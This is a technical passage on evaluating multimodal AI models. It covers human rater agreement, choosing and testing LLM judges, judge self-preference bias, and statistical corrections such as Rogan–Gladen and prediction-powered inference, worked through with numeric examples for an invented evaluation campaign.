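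The labels also rest on different evidence, because the third person rated only the disputed screens and might have objected to some of the 583 undisputed ones. Seeing only disputed cases may also make that person more hesitant than seeing a normal mixture would. Agreement should therefore be calculated from the first two raters' complete sets of ratings, before disputes are settled. Those two raters agreed on whether the frames were enough for 83.0% of screens, with a kappa of 0.717.

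For grades on a scale, it is usually better to average several independent ratings. If alpha is treated as the reliability of one rater, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average of k raters:

reliability = k × alpha/(1 + (k − 1) × alpha)

At TerraVis's lower alpha of 0.513, averaging three raters' scores would give a reliability of 0.76, and averaging five would give 0.84. But adding raters can't correct a mistake they all make. In one TerraVis image, all three raters missed garbled print in an open book.

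### When to keep the disagreement

The team should store every individual rating, because an average can hide disagreement between raters. Three TerraVis raters gave one unusual image grades of 3, 5 and 1. Their average is 3, the same as if all three had given the image a 3, meaning partly consistent.

When raters disagree about something that has a right answer, such as whether a hand has five or six fingers, a third person can check the image. Other disagreements come from ambiguous prompts, such as Gecko's "a futuristic sculpture made of smooth metal", where two people may reasonably expect different things. A tie-break would present one person's idea of "futuristic" as fact, so it is more accurate to report that two of three raters accepted the image.

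Raters can also disagree widely on questions of values. When Zhang and colleagues asked which of two videos was more ethical and fair, agreement between raters (alpha) was only 0.177 among marketplace workers and 0.107 among trained laboratory recruits. With agreement that low, a majority vote depends more on who happened to be rating than on the videos.

Deleting items that raters disagree on raises the reported agreement but can make the test easier. Wiles and colleagues found that prompts with high disagreement were much longer than those with high agreement. Among prompts from existing datasets, the averages were 173 and 54 characters. A team that kept only the undisputed prompts would lose many of the complex scenes that are hard for models. Teams should delete only faulty items and publish results with and without the disputed ones.

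Raters can also agree with each other but disagree with the answer key. In Ben-Ami and colleagues' study, the final human labels differed from the benchmarks' timestamps on 24–30% of screens. Both labels can be right, because the timestamps mark when the video shows the relevant evidence, but people can sometimes work out the answer earlier or need to see more.

### The cost for the invented campaign

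If people rate 1% of the campaign's 720,000 instances, that makes 7,200 instances. With three raters each and two minutes per rating, the work is

7,200 × 3 = 21,600 ratings
21,600 × 2 minutes = 720 hours

At $10 an hour, the raters' pay would come to $7,200, not including marketplace fees, training and check items. If twenty people split the work evenly, each would work 36 hours. With a limit of 250 ratings per person, the team would need at least 87 raters.

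Using two raters and a tie-breaker would require fewer ratings. If 35% of instances needed a third opinion, as in the 900-screen study, the total would be about 16,900 ratings, or 565 hours. This method suits yes-or-no questions with a right answer. Three independent ratings are better for grades and matters of taste.

The team should pick the instances at random, with the same number from every configuration and family. That gives 60 per configuration in each family, with an interval of ±11.6 points at 70% correct. Even if the team used all 7,200 instances on the two generation families, each configuration would have 180 per family and an interval of ±6.7 points. Human ratings on this scale can't rank 20 configurations on their own. They are mainly useful for measuring and correcting the judge's errors.

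### Choosing which pairs to compare

The number of side-by-side comparisons grows faster than the number of models. Five models form 10 pairs, and the campaign's 20 configurations form 190. Comparing every pair on all 2,000 prompts in the image-generation family would take 380,000 choices, even with only one rater per comparison.

Zhang and colleagues reduced the number of pairs people had to rate by choosing them adaptively. They compared five video models on 200 prompts, which made 2,000 pairs of videos. Automatic measures first scored the videos, and raters began with 200 pairs whose scores were close. The software then estimated each model's strength and used the estimates to choose which of the remaining pairs to show, skipping many in which one model was clearly stronger. It updated the estimates after each batch and stopped once the rankings had not changed for several batches.

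The strengths come from the Rao–Kupper model, which allows for ties. If models i and j have strengths pᵢ and pⱼ, the probability that a rater prefers i is

P(i preferred) = pᵢ/(pᵢ + θpⱼ)

where θ is at least 1 and a larger value means more ties. With strengths of 3 and 1 and θ = 1.5, the stronger model wins 67% of the time, the weaker wins 18% and the other 15% are ties. A simple win rate would be misleading here, because a model that mostly faced strong opponents would look worse than it was. The Rao–Kupper model takes the opponents' strength into account.

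Raters needed to judge an average of 1,068 pairs instead of 2,000, or 47% fewer, and the models ranked in the same order. However, the score for the best model, Gen2, became less precise. Gen2 was so far ahead that about three-quarters of the skipped comparisons involved it, which left its score with a wide interval, though even the bottom of that interval was above the other models' scores. Zhang and colleagues also project that the work will grow almost linearly with the number of models, but they based this on groups of two to four, so it may not hold for 20.

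In the invented campaign, the team could rank the configurations roughly from single-output ratings, then compare only neighbours in the ranking. With 19 neighbouring pairs, 100 prompts and three raters, this would take 5,700 choices. If the team takes the majority choice on each prompt and ignores ties, 100 prompts would give an 80% chance of detecting a preference of about 64 to 36. Closer pairs would need more prompts. The team should keep these comparisons separate from the random sample used to check the judge, because the pairs are chosen to be close and would misrepresent how often the judge is wrong on ordinary outputs.

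## Choosing and testing an automatic rater

People will rate about 1% of the invented campaign's instances, so nearly all of its scores will come from automatic raters. The team has to choose a rater for each probe family and find out how often that rater is wrong.

### Types of automatic rater

| Type | How it works | Suitable tasks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Compares the answer with a key | Multiple-choice questions, counts, short text in images | Rejects correct answers in an unexpected form |
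| Detector or similar tool | Finds objects, faces or shapes with specialised vision software | Checking that an image contains named objects, or that an edit preserves a face | Can fail on unfamiliar kinds of image |
| Whole-set statistic | Compares many generated images with many real ones | Following one image generator during development | Cannot score a single output |
| Trained scoring model | Predicts a rating after training on earlier ratings | Overall preference between two images | Can reward superficial features |
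| General model with a rubric | Answers written questions about the output | Written answers and generated media | Errors vary by task and by tested model |

Exact matching is the best option for short, fixed answers because anyone can reproduce the scores. To prepare for it, *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) had models put their answers to 1,391 visual puzzles between special tags. But a matching rule can be too strict. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models to pick out coloured blocks marked with letters, and the models called blue "cyan" in two of the 12 scenes. Each model scored 2 points lower out of 12 when both the letter and the colour had to match than when only the letter did.

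Detectors can become outdated as image generators improve. GenEval, an older benchmark, uses one to check the number, colour and position of objects. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for controlling image generators, reports that GPT-5.5 accepted 190 (83.7%) of 227 images from the method that GenEval's detector had rejected. If GPT-5.5 was right, most of these rejections were mistakes. The audit did not cover images that the detector had accepted, so it could not show whether any of those should have been rejected.

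Specialised tools still work well for narrow questions. *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks* (2025) uses a face-comparison tool to test whether an edit changes someone's face, and a general model to check text in images.

Whole-set statistics such as FID are a poor basis for comparing strong generators. In *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026), Drifting-L had a better FID than iMF-XL/2 (1.24 against 1.48; lower is better) but did worse on every other measure.

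Trained scoring models are inexpensive to run and fairly good at predicting overall preference. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025) compared four of them with five general models, all now old, on pairs of generated images. The best trained model, PickScore, agreed with people about as well as the best general model, GPT-4o, although both kappas were low (0.164 and 0.176). The trained models gave only an overall score, so they couldn't show whether the problem was the anatomy or the composition. They can also score images highly for the wrong reasons. *Guidance Matters* (2026) found that such models tend to favour saturated colours, and that scores from HPS v2, another of the four, rose with the guidance scale, a setting that makes a generator follow its prompt more strongly.

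A small model can learn to judge separate criteria. In *FRABench and GenEval*, Hong, Ying and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge largely on GPT-4o's verdicts. The judge is called GenEval but is unrelated to the detector-based benchmark of the same name. On general quality criteria for answers about images, the judge's agreement with people was 78.2%, compared with 55.6% for the same model before training and 79.1% for GPT-4o.

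A general model with a rubric is the most flexible option. VRIQ uses one to check whether a model has described a puzzle correctly. The judge, GPT-5.2, receives the image, a human-verified reference description, and the tested model's description. Its instructions define a pass and a fail, and require a one- or two-sentence reason before the verdict.

In the invented campaign, exact matching suits the counting and text-reading families, as well as any multiple-choice questions in the video and sound families. Written answers in the video and sound families need a general judge, as do the generated images and videos.

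### Sensitivity and specificity

A judge can make two kinds of mistake: rejecting a correct answer or accepting a wrong one. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers it accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Suppose two judges mark the same 1,000 answers, of which 700 are correct:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted, out of 700 | 665 | 595 |
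| Wrong answers rejected, out of 300 | 210 | 280 |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 85% |
| Specificity | 70% | 93% |
| Overall agreement with people | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Raw judge score | 75.5% | 61.5% |

The judges have identical overall agreement, but their scores for the same answers are 14 points apart. Judge A accepts 90 wrong answers and rejects 35 correct ones, so its score is too high. Judge B does the reverse, so its score is too low. Their kappa values are also close, at 0.69 for A and 0.72 for B.

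Overall agreement also depends on how often the tested model is right. If judge A's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would agree with people 92.5% of the time on a model that was right on 90% of items, but only 77.5% of the time on one that was right on 30%. A published agreement figure may therefore be a poor predictor of how well a judge will do on other models.

### Selecting a judge step by step

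Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Order Is Not Layout*, describe a judge selection in enough detail to copy. They studied whether image generators tend to place the first thing named in a prompt on the left. Asked for the 3 and the 9 on a clock face, for example, a biased generator puts the 3 on the left, where the 9 belongs. They used six metrics, which covered new images and edits of existing ones, and selected a judge as follows:

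1. They wrote rules for sorting every output into one of three labels. For some metrics, label 1 meant that the first-named thing was on the left, label 2 that it was on the right, and label 0 that the image was unusable.
2. They drew 400 outputs at random for each metric from the work of nine image generators, or 2,400 in all.
3. Experts labelled these outputs by the written rules.
4. Four candidate judges labelled the same outputs.
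5. They cross-tabulated each judge's labels with the experts', calculated kappa and chose the judge with the highest value.

The published cross-tabulations also give the share of each human label that the judges matched:

| Judge | Kappa | Overall agreement | Label 1 matched | Label 2 matched | Label 0 matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.81 | 90.4% | 92.2% | 83.8% | 93.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.72 | 86.3% | 92.0% | 69.4% | 87.4% |
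| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.62 | 80.7% | 86.1% | 62.8% | 86.6% |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1-7B | 0.47 | 74.5% | 83.9% | 46.6% | 76.6% |

These shares are useful for the same reason as sensitivity and specificity, though they are not quite equivalent because labels 1 and 2 do not mean "correct" and "wrong" on every metric. The top two judges recognised label 1 equally well but were 14 points apart on label 2, which was much rarer.

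Those errors would have changed the study's findings. When a prompt named things in the opposite order to their real positions, the generators scored 9.2% for new images using the experts' labels, 12.5% using Qwen3-VL's and 24.3% using InternVL3's. Qwen3-VL came within 5 points of the human figure on all six metrics, while each of the other judges was off by 15 points or more on at least one.

Even so, Qwen3-VL was not the best judge for every metric. When measuring how strong the left-right habit was in new images, human labels gave 90.3, InternVL3 90.2 and Qwen3-VL 94.2. The kappas combine all six metrics and all nine generators, so they cannot show where a judge is weak. One of the nine generators, Qwen-Image, is also related to the chosen judge. The invented campaign should follow the same steps, but choose a judge for each family and check its errors separately for different groups of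 models.

### How agreement varies by medium and model

Patel and colleagues break down the agreement between their Gemini judge and human annotators by medium:

| Medium | Scott's pi | Agreement | Outputs judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.31 | 74.4% | 281 |
| Audio | 0.45 | 73.6% | 284 |
| Text | 0.34 | 70.9% | 519 |
| Images | 0.28 | 66.5% | 415 |
| All | 0.41 | 70.8% | 1,499 |

Video has the highest raw agreement but a lower pi than audio. Its two figures imply that about three-quarters of the video marks fell in the same category, so chance agreement is high. The overall pi is higher than the pi for three of the four media, probably because pass rates differed between media. If so, part of the overall pi reflects those differences rather than the rater's ability to tell good outputs from bad within one medium.

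To find out why the judge and the annotators disagreed, Patel and colleagues read 20 cases of each kind of disagreement. When the judge failed an output that a person had passed, it was usually because the rubric didn't allow for every good way to meet an open-ended request. The outputs that the judge passed and a person failed were usually edits of an image or video that did not stay faithful to the original. The judge had access to the original, so missing information was not the cause. Both groups also included plain mistakes, such as taking a 30-second recording for a 20-second one.

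The figures probably understate how well the judge could do, because its task differed from the annotators'. The annotators saw the whole response and no rubric. The judge graded one medium at a time, and an output passed only if it met every criterion. Requiring every criterion to be met can greatly reduce sensitivity. If the judge wrongly fails each of six criteria 5% of the time, independently, it will reject 26% of correct outputs.

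Agreement was much higher in VRIQ, where the judge and the annotators applied the same criterion to the same descriptions. Five models described 209 puzzles each, and the judge agreed with people on 92.8% of the 1,045 descriptions, with a kappa of 0.86. It varied by model:

| Tested model | Agreement with people | Descriptions the judge passed |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 97.1% | 12.0% |
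| Claude Opus 5 | 93.8% | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.9% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.0% | 62.2% |

The judge did best on LLaVA, the weakest model, probably because most of its descriptions were obviously wrong. The 92.3% agreement for GPT-4o is less impressive than it looks, because the judge rejected only 16 of GPT-4o's descriptions and disagreed with people on just as many. If people passed about the same share as the judge did, kappa was about 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for LLaVA. The overall kappa is high partly because the judge separated LLaVA's mostly bad descriptions from GPT-4o's much better ones, which is far easier than finding the few bad ones among GPT-4o's.

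### How judge errors distort a ranking

If a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every model, its scores keep the models in the right order on average but shrink the gaps between them. With both at 90%, a true gap of 2 points becomes 1.6.

The order can change when the error rates differ. Suppose model X is right on 72% of items and model Y on 70%. Y's wrong answers are fluent and detailed, so the judge accepts more of them:

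| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 90% | 92% |
| Judge's specificity | 90% | 80% |
| Judge's agreement with people | 90.0% | 88.4% |
| Raw judge score | 67.6% | 70.4% |

The judge turns X's 2-point lead into a 2.8-point deficit, although it agrees with people almost equally often on both models. Adding items would only make the wrong result look more certain.

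A mediocre judge can still rank models well if its mistakes affect them all about equally. *UniGenBench++* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, found that Qwen2.5-VL-72B agreed with people less often than stronger judges did, but its ranking of the generators correlated at 0.90 with the human ranking. As with benchmark subsets, though, it may have ordered closely matched generators differently than people did.

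### Judges from the same family

One possible reason for unequal errors is that a judge favours its own outputs or those of related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) tested this with image captions. Twelve multimodal models each captioned 4,500 images. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written reference captions and once without, giving about 1.3 million scores in total.

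A model might give its own captions high marks because it scores all captions highly or because its captions are good. Koyama and colleagues therefore adjusted for each judge's average and spread, then compared the marks different judges gave the same model's captions. All 12 judges favoured their own captions, both with and without references. If there were no bias and each judge were equally likely to mark its own captions above or below the average, all 12 would mark them above it about once in 4,000 tries. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave full marks to one of its own captions that mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture.

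Judges also tended to favour captions from related models. Among four models built on Qwen, nine of the 12 scores for one another's captions were above average, and LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, also favoured each other, so choosing a judge from another developer doesn't rule out bias. The results are in standardised units and don't show how many points a favoured model would gain. They also cover only one-sentence captions.

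Zhang, Sun and colleagues found no family effect in a much smaller test. Nine models described 12 silent animations of moving triangles, and three judges (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-72B) scored how much intention each description attributed to the triangles, from 0 to 5. Of the 324 scores, 60 came from a judge in the same family as the tested model. Removing those 60 did not change the median score for any of the three kinds of animation.

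This is weak evidence against bias in a ranking. A median of whole-number scores can stay the same when many of the scores shift, and these medians combined all nine models, so they could hide a small advantage for one model. *CAREBench* (2026), a text-only benchmark of child-safety risks, examined scores for individual models and also found no strong pattern. Family bias seems to depend on the task, so evaluators have to test for it on the outputs from their own campaign.

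Evaluations often use a second judge from another model family as a check. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) tests a Qwen image generator, among other models, and scores one benchmark separately with a Qwen judge and an InternVL judge. This check was particularly important for VRIQ because GPT-5.2 had both drafted the reference descriptions and judged two OpenAI models. Claude Opus 4.8 relabelled all 1,045 descriptions without access to GPT-5.2's verdicts, and the two judges agreed on 97.4%.

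The 97.4% agreement between GPT-5.2 and Claude is good evidence that the scores did not depend much on which model judged, but weaker evidence that the scores were right. GPT-5.2 differed from people on about 75 descriptions and from Claude on only about 27, so Claude must have given the same verdict as GPT-5.2 on at least 48 of the 75. People may have been wrong about some of these, but the rest are errors that both models made, and comparing the models with each other cannot reveal them.

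### Showing the judge the expected answer

A judge usually needs to be given the correct answer, especially for questions that are difficult for it, but it should not be given the expected score. Zhang, Sun and colleagues found that an early version of their judges' instructions included the typical human score for each animation, such as "Expected Intent: 4-5". They removed this line and had the same judges rescore the same descriptions. The average intention score for animations in which one triangle tricks or persuades another fell from 2.46 to 2.31. The main findings did not change, but the models had looked slightly more human partly because the judges had been given the human score.

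Reference answers can also change how much a judge favors its own outputs. In Koyama and colleagues' test, adding human captions reduced this self-preference in some judges, including GPT-4o, and increased it in others, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team should therefore test the judge with exactly the information it will receive in the full run, and always hide the tested model's name.

### A test for each probe family

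Zhang, Sun and colleagues required candidate judges to pass a test before using them. Each candidate scored 14 published examples five times each. To pass, its scores had to be close to the known human scores at least 80% of the time and stable across the five attempts. Six of seven low-cost candidates passed, and GPT-5 mini failed because its scores varied too much. The three judges chosen got every example right and cost 81% less than a panel of larger models.

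Setting the pass mark in advance is good practice, but 14 examples are too few, because a judge that gets all 14 right could still be wrong on nearly a fifth of such cases. The examples were human descriptions and textbook phrases, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues did not measure how often the judge agreed with people on the models' own answers.

For each family that needs a judge, the invented campaign could run a larger test on real outputs:

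1. Write the rubric, the list of candidate judges and the pass marks into the registered plan. Include candidates from at least two model families.
2. Collect 400 outputs, 20 from each configuration, spread over the family's 200 tuning items.
3. Have two people label each output independently, with a third to settle disagreements. At two minutes per label, the first two labels take about 27 hours.
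4. Run every candidate on the same outputs and calculate its sensitivity and specificity, both overall and for groups of configurations, such as those from one developer.
5. Accept the best candidate if both figures are at least 90% and no group has clearly different error rates.
6. Repeat the check on the 1,200 human-rated instances per family from the full run before publishing any scores.

The 90% pass mark is a compromise. A rater that just meets it shrinks a 2-point gap to 1.6 points, so detecting the gap takes at least 50% more items. At 80% for both, the gap would shrink to 1.2 points and the number of items needed would nearly triple.

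Some tasks are too ambiguous for any judge to reach 90%, so the team should also compare the judge with individual people. In *UniGenBench++*, individual annotators matched the consensus of the others on 94.8% of 1,200 judgments, while a trained judge matched the human consensus on 83%. That gap suggests a weakness in the judge. If people had matched each other only 83% of the time, the rubric would be the first thing to fix.

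The test can detect only large differences between groups. If 70% of outputs are correct, a group of five configurations has about 30 wrong answers among its 100 outputs, so if the measured specificity is 90%, the true value could be anywhere from 74% to 97%. The full-run sample has about 90 wrong answers per group, which narrows the range to 82–95%. A 10-point difference in specificity would still move a score by 3 points, so the team should not rely on judge scores alone to separate close competitors.

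Families that use exact matching need a simpler check. One person can read 100 answers that the rule rejected and look for correct ones, then read 100 that it accepted.

### When a judge fails the test

The team should first read the disagreements, as Patel and colleagues did, because the remedy depends on the cause. If the judge rejects good outputs that the rubric did not anticipate, the team should rewrite the criteria. If it passes edits that make unwanted changes to the original, the team should add a separate question about what should have stayed the same.

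If the judge overlooks visible details, directing it to the relevant part of the image may help. *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark of difficult image requests, breaks each prompt into questions and scores images using visual grounding, which ties each answer to a part of the image. Counting and negation deserve particular attention because a scorer trained on 40,000 human ratings failed on both in *DynEval* (2026).

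Another option is a panel of judges from different model families. Koyama and colleagues combined five judges and cut self-preference to 0.15 standardised units, from 1.08 for GPT-4o alone. The panel's correlation with human ratings was slightly higher than GPT-4o's on one caption dataset (56.4 against 56.1) and lower on another (59.0 against 61.5). Weighting the judges may improve agreement with people. In *CAREBench*, a weighted panel had a kappa of 0.55 with human annotators, compared with 0.50 for a simple average. However, a panel of five costs about five times as much to run as a single judge and, like a panel of people, is poor at correcting mistakes its members share.

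After any change, the team should repeat the test on new outputs, for the same reason it keeps tuning items separate from evaluation items. If the judge still misses the pass mark but makes similar errors on every model, a statistical correction based on the human labels may be enough. If its errors differ by model and nothing fixes them, the team should either change the task so that exact matching works or publish only the human ratings for that family, with their wide intervals.

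## Combining human and automatic ratings in one score

Human ratings are accurate but few, so the standard method is to have an automatic judge score every instance and people score a random sample. The judge's scores are biased, and the instances scored by both, called the calibration set, show how much too high or too low the judge's total is.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, describes the common practice of checking that an LLM judge agrees well enough with people, then discarding the human ratings and reporting only the judge's scores.

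Good agreement between an automatic judge and people does not by itself justify combining their ratings in one score. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge that agrees with people on 90% of answers can still put a model's score 10 points too high or too low. In the worst case, it could put two models in the wrong order when they are nearly 20 points apart. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated comparisons between equally good systems, where any significant difference is a false alarm. On yes-or-no marks, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 produced false alarms about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. On five-point grades, false alarms were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent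 judge adds little noise, so even a small bias towards one system looks significant.

The human-rated part has to be a random sample, or at least one in which the team knows every instance's chance of selection. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) took conversations in which users had rated every response and drew samples that included rejected responses about twice as often as others. When they analysed these samples as if they were random, their estimates of average satisfaction were wrong. Larger samples didn't remove the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. A campaign would have the same problem if it sent people mainly the instances that looked suspicious. If the team knows the unequal chances, it can correct for them by weighting each rating by the inverse of its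 instance's chance of selection. The rating of an instance with a 1-in-20 chance then counts for 20 instances.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A raw judge score includes correct answers that the judge accepted and wrong answers that it should have rejected. If T is the true share of correct answers, then on average

raw score = T × sensitivity + (1 − T) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms in T gives

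raw score = T × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity

and solving for T gives

T = (raw score + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI judges. The denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts wrong answers at the same rate as correct ones. When the denominator is close to 0, small errors in the calibration figures produce large errors in the result.

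Suppose a judge scores two models, and people have rated 100 correct and 100 wrong answers from each to estimate its error rates:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Corrected score | 66.7% | 75.7% |

For model A, the corrected score is (0.70 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.40/0.60 = 66.7%. Out of 1,000 answers from model A, the judge accepts 600 of the 667 correct ones and 100 of the 333 wrong ones. Out of 1,000 from model B, it rejects 114 correct answers and accepts only 36 wrong ones. The correction turns A's 2-point lead in the raw scores into a 9-point lead for B.

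The order reverses only because each model has its own error rates. If the team pooled the two calibration sets, it would use a sensitivity of 0.875 and a specificity of 0.775 for both models. The corrected scores would then be 73.1% for A and 70.0% for B, still in the wrong order.

### How certain the corrected scores are

The standard error has to allow for chance in the calibration set as well as in the judge's scores. In Lee and colleagues' formula, R is the raw score, Se the sensitivity, Sp the specificity, n the number of answers the judge scored, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of correct and wrong answers in the calibration set:

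SE² = [R(1 − R)/n + (1 − T)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + T² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁]/(Se + Sp − 1)²

Only the first term gets smaller as the judge scores more answers. With 100 calibration answers of each kind, the other two terms keep the standard error to at least 4.2 points for model A and 4.1 for model B, however many answers the judge scores. The standard error of the difference is therefore at least √(4.2² + 4.1²), or about 5.8 points, and the 95% interval for B's 9-point lead runs from about −2 to 20. Because this interval includes zero, these data do not establish the lead, though it is plausible.

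The formula is unreliable for small samples, so Lee and colleagues adjust the counts before calculating a 95% interval. They add 1.92 acceptances and 1.92 rejections to the judge's totals, and one success and one failure to the counts behind each error rate. They recalculate T and its standard error from these figures, then move the centre by

2 × 1.96² × [T × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ − (1 − T) × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀]

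and extend the interval 1.96 standard errors to either side, cutting it off at 0% and 100%. If the judge scored 2,000 independent answers from each model, the interval would be 58.1% to 76.4% for A and 68.0% to 85.4% for B. In Lee and colleagues' simulations of a judge with model A's error rates, these intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time. Ordinary intervals around the raw score almost never did, except at a few values of the true score.

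The calibration answers don't have to be half correct and half wrong. Lee and colleagues recommend a pilot of about ten of each, then splitting the rest according to

m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/R − 1) × √((1 − Sp)/(1 − Se))

For model B this gives 64 wrong answers and 136 correct ones, which cuts the standard error from 4.1 points to 3.7. For model A it makes almost no difference.

Finding a fixed number of wrong answers can take many human ratings. If people rated randomly chosen answers, they would need to rate about 300 from model A and 410 from model B to find 100 wrong ones for each. Those 710 ratings would establish B's lead without an automatic judge, because the standard error of the difference between the two human averages would be only 3.4 points.

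The Rogan–Gladen correction can be less precise than the human ratings it uses. Lee and colleagues found that a judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity improves on human ratings alone only if the true score is between about 17% and 83%. If both figures are 85%, it never does. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, was accurate enough to help, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

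### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the total without estimating sensitivity and specificity. It takes the judge's average over all the instances and adds the average difference between the human and judge marks in the calibration set:

PPI score = judge's average + average of (human mark − judge mark)

Suppose people rate a random 300 of model A's answers:

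| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: correct | 184 | 20 | 204 |
| People: wrong | 32 | 64 | 96 |
| Total | 216 | 84 | 300 |

The judge accepted 72% of these answers and people accepted 68%, so the judge's rate was 4 points too high. The judge accepted 70% of all model A's answers, and subtracting the 4 points gives a PPI score of 66.0%.

The human ratings alone would have given 68.0%. PPI gives a lower figure because the judge accepted more answers in the sample than it did overall, a sign that the sample may have been slightly better than average. But PPI lowers the score by the full 2 points, which puts too much trust in a judge this noisy. The tuned version, PPI++, multiplies the adjustment by a weight, λ:

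tuned score = human average + λ × (judge's average overall − judge's average in the sample)

A weight of 0 leaves out the judge's marks, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. The best weight is the covariance of the human and judge marks divided by the variance of the judge's marks. Here it is 0.61, so the tuned score is 68.0 − 0.61 × 2 = 66.8%.

For yes-or-no marks, a simpler calculation gives the same answer. People found that 85.2% of the answers the judge accepted and 23.8% of those it rejected were correct. Since the judge accepted 70% of all answers and rejected 30%, the estimate is 0.7 × 85.2 + 0.3 × 23.8 = 66.8%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives 64.5% from the same table.

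The methods also differ in precision. The next table returns to the original models A and B and assumes that people rate 200 random answers from each, while the judge scores a very large number:

| Method | Standard error, A | Standard error, B | 95% interval for B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings only | 3.3 points | 3.0 points | 0.2 to 17.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 4.2 points | 3.6 points | −1.9 to 20.0 points |
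| PPI | 2.9 points | 2.7 points | 1.3 to 16.8 points |
| Tuned PPI | 2.6 points | 2.3 points | 2.2 to 15.9 points |

With the same number of human ratings, tuned PPI would establish B's lead and Rogan–Gladen would not.

### Why two analyses favour different corrections

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen when the calibration set is a random sample and both sets are large, unless the judge is perfect. For yes-or-no marks, tuned PPI is as precise as any standard method can be. Estimating the true score, sensitivity and specificity together by maximum likelihood does equally well. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a constrained version of this maximum-likelihood method, which can also allow for a judge whose error rates vary between kinds of output.

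Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, using a random 10% of the votes for calibration. The 90% intervals for the win rates were 27 to 30 points wide with tuned PPI, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. The judges were poor, with sensitivity and specificity adding up to between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is no better than guessing. The calibration sets had only 41 to 49 votes, and a simple interval from those votes alone would have been about 24 to 26 points wide. Tuned PPI was much the best of the three corrections, but the judges' ratings apparently added nothing useful.

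Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen anyway, because it can be used when the calibration set and the test have different shares of correct answers. PPI assumes that the judge's average error is the same in both. In model A's balanced calibration set, people marked 50% of the 200 answers correct and the judge accepted 60%, so PPI would subtract 10 points from the raw score and report 60.0%. Tuned PPI would do even worse, at 56.3%, because it gives weight to the 50% human average. Rogan–Gladen still gives 66.7%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation that kept the true test score at 50% and varied the share of correct answers in the calibration set from 25% to 75%.

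Rogan–Gladen instead assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets, which can also be false. Suppose the calibration images are large and clear, and the judge rejects 70% of the wrong answers about them but only 60% of the wrong answers about the smaller test images. Model A's raw score would then be 73.3% and its corrected score 72.2%, but its true score is 66.7%.

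The two recommendations therefore suit different situations. The invented campaign can draw its calibration set at random from its own instances after the run, so it should use tuned PPI. A team that must reuse human ratings from an earlier campaign should use Rogan–Gladen, and should rate a few dozen new outputs to check that the judge's error rates haven't changed. PPI also works for grades and rubric scores, because the average human-minus-judge difference is still meaningful for them.

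Neither method can correct errors in the human ratings. If raters miss a sixth finger as often as the judge does, the corrected score won't reflect that flaw either.

### How much human work a judge saves

The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's marks and the human marks. With tuned PPI and a very large number of judge scores, the variance is 1 − ρ² times what the human ratings alone would give. Each human rating therefore does the work of

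1/(1 − ρ²)

ratings. For model A, ρ² is 0.38 and the gain is 1.6. With a limited number of judge scores, the effective sample size, meaning the number of human ratings that would be equally precise without a judge, is

effective sample size = m/(1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N))

where m is the number of human-rated instances and N is the total. If people rate 200 of 2,000 independent answers from model A, the ratings are worth about 304.

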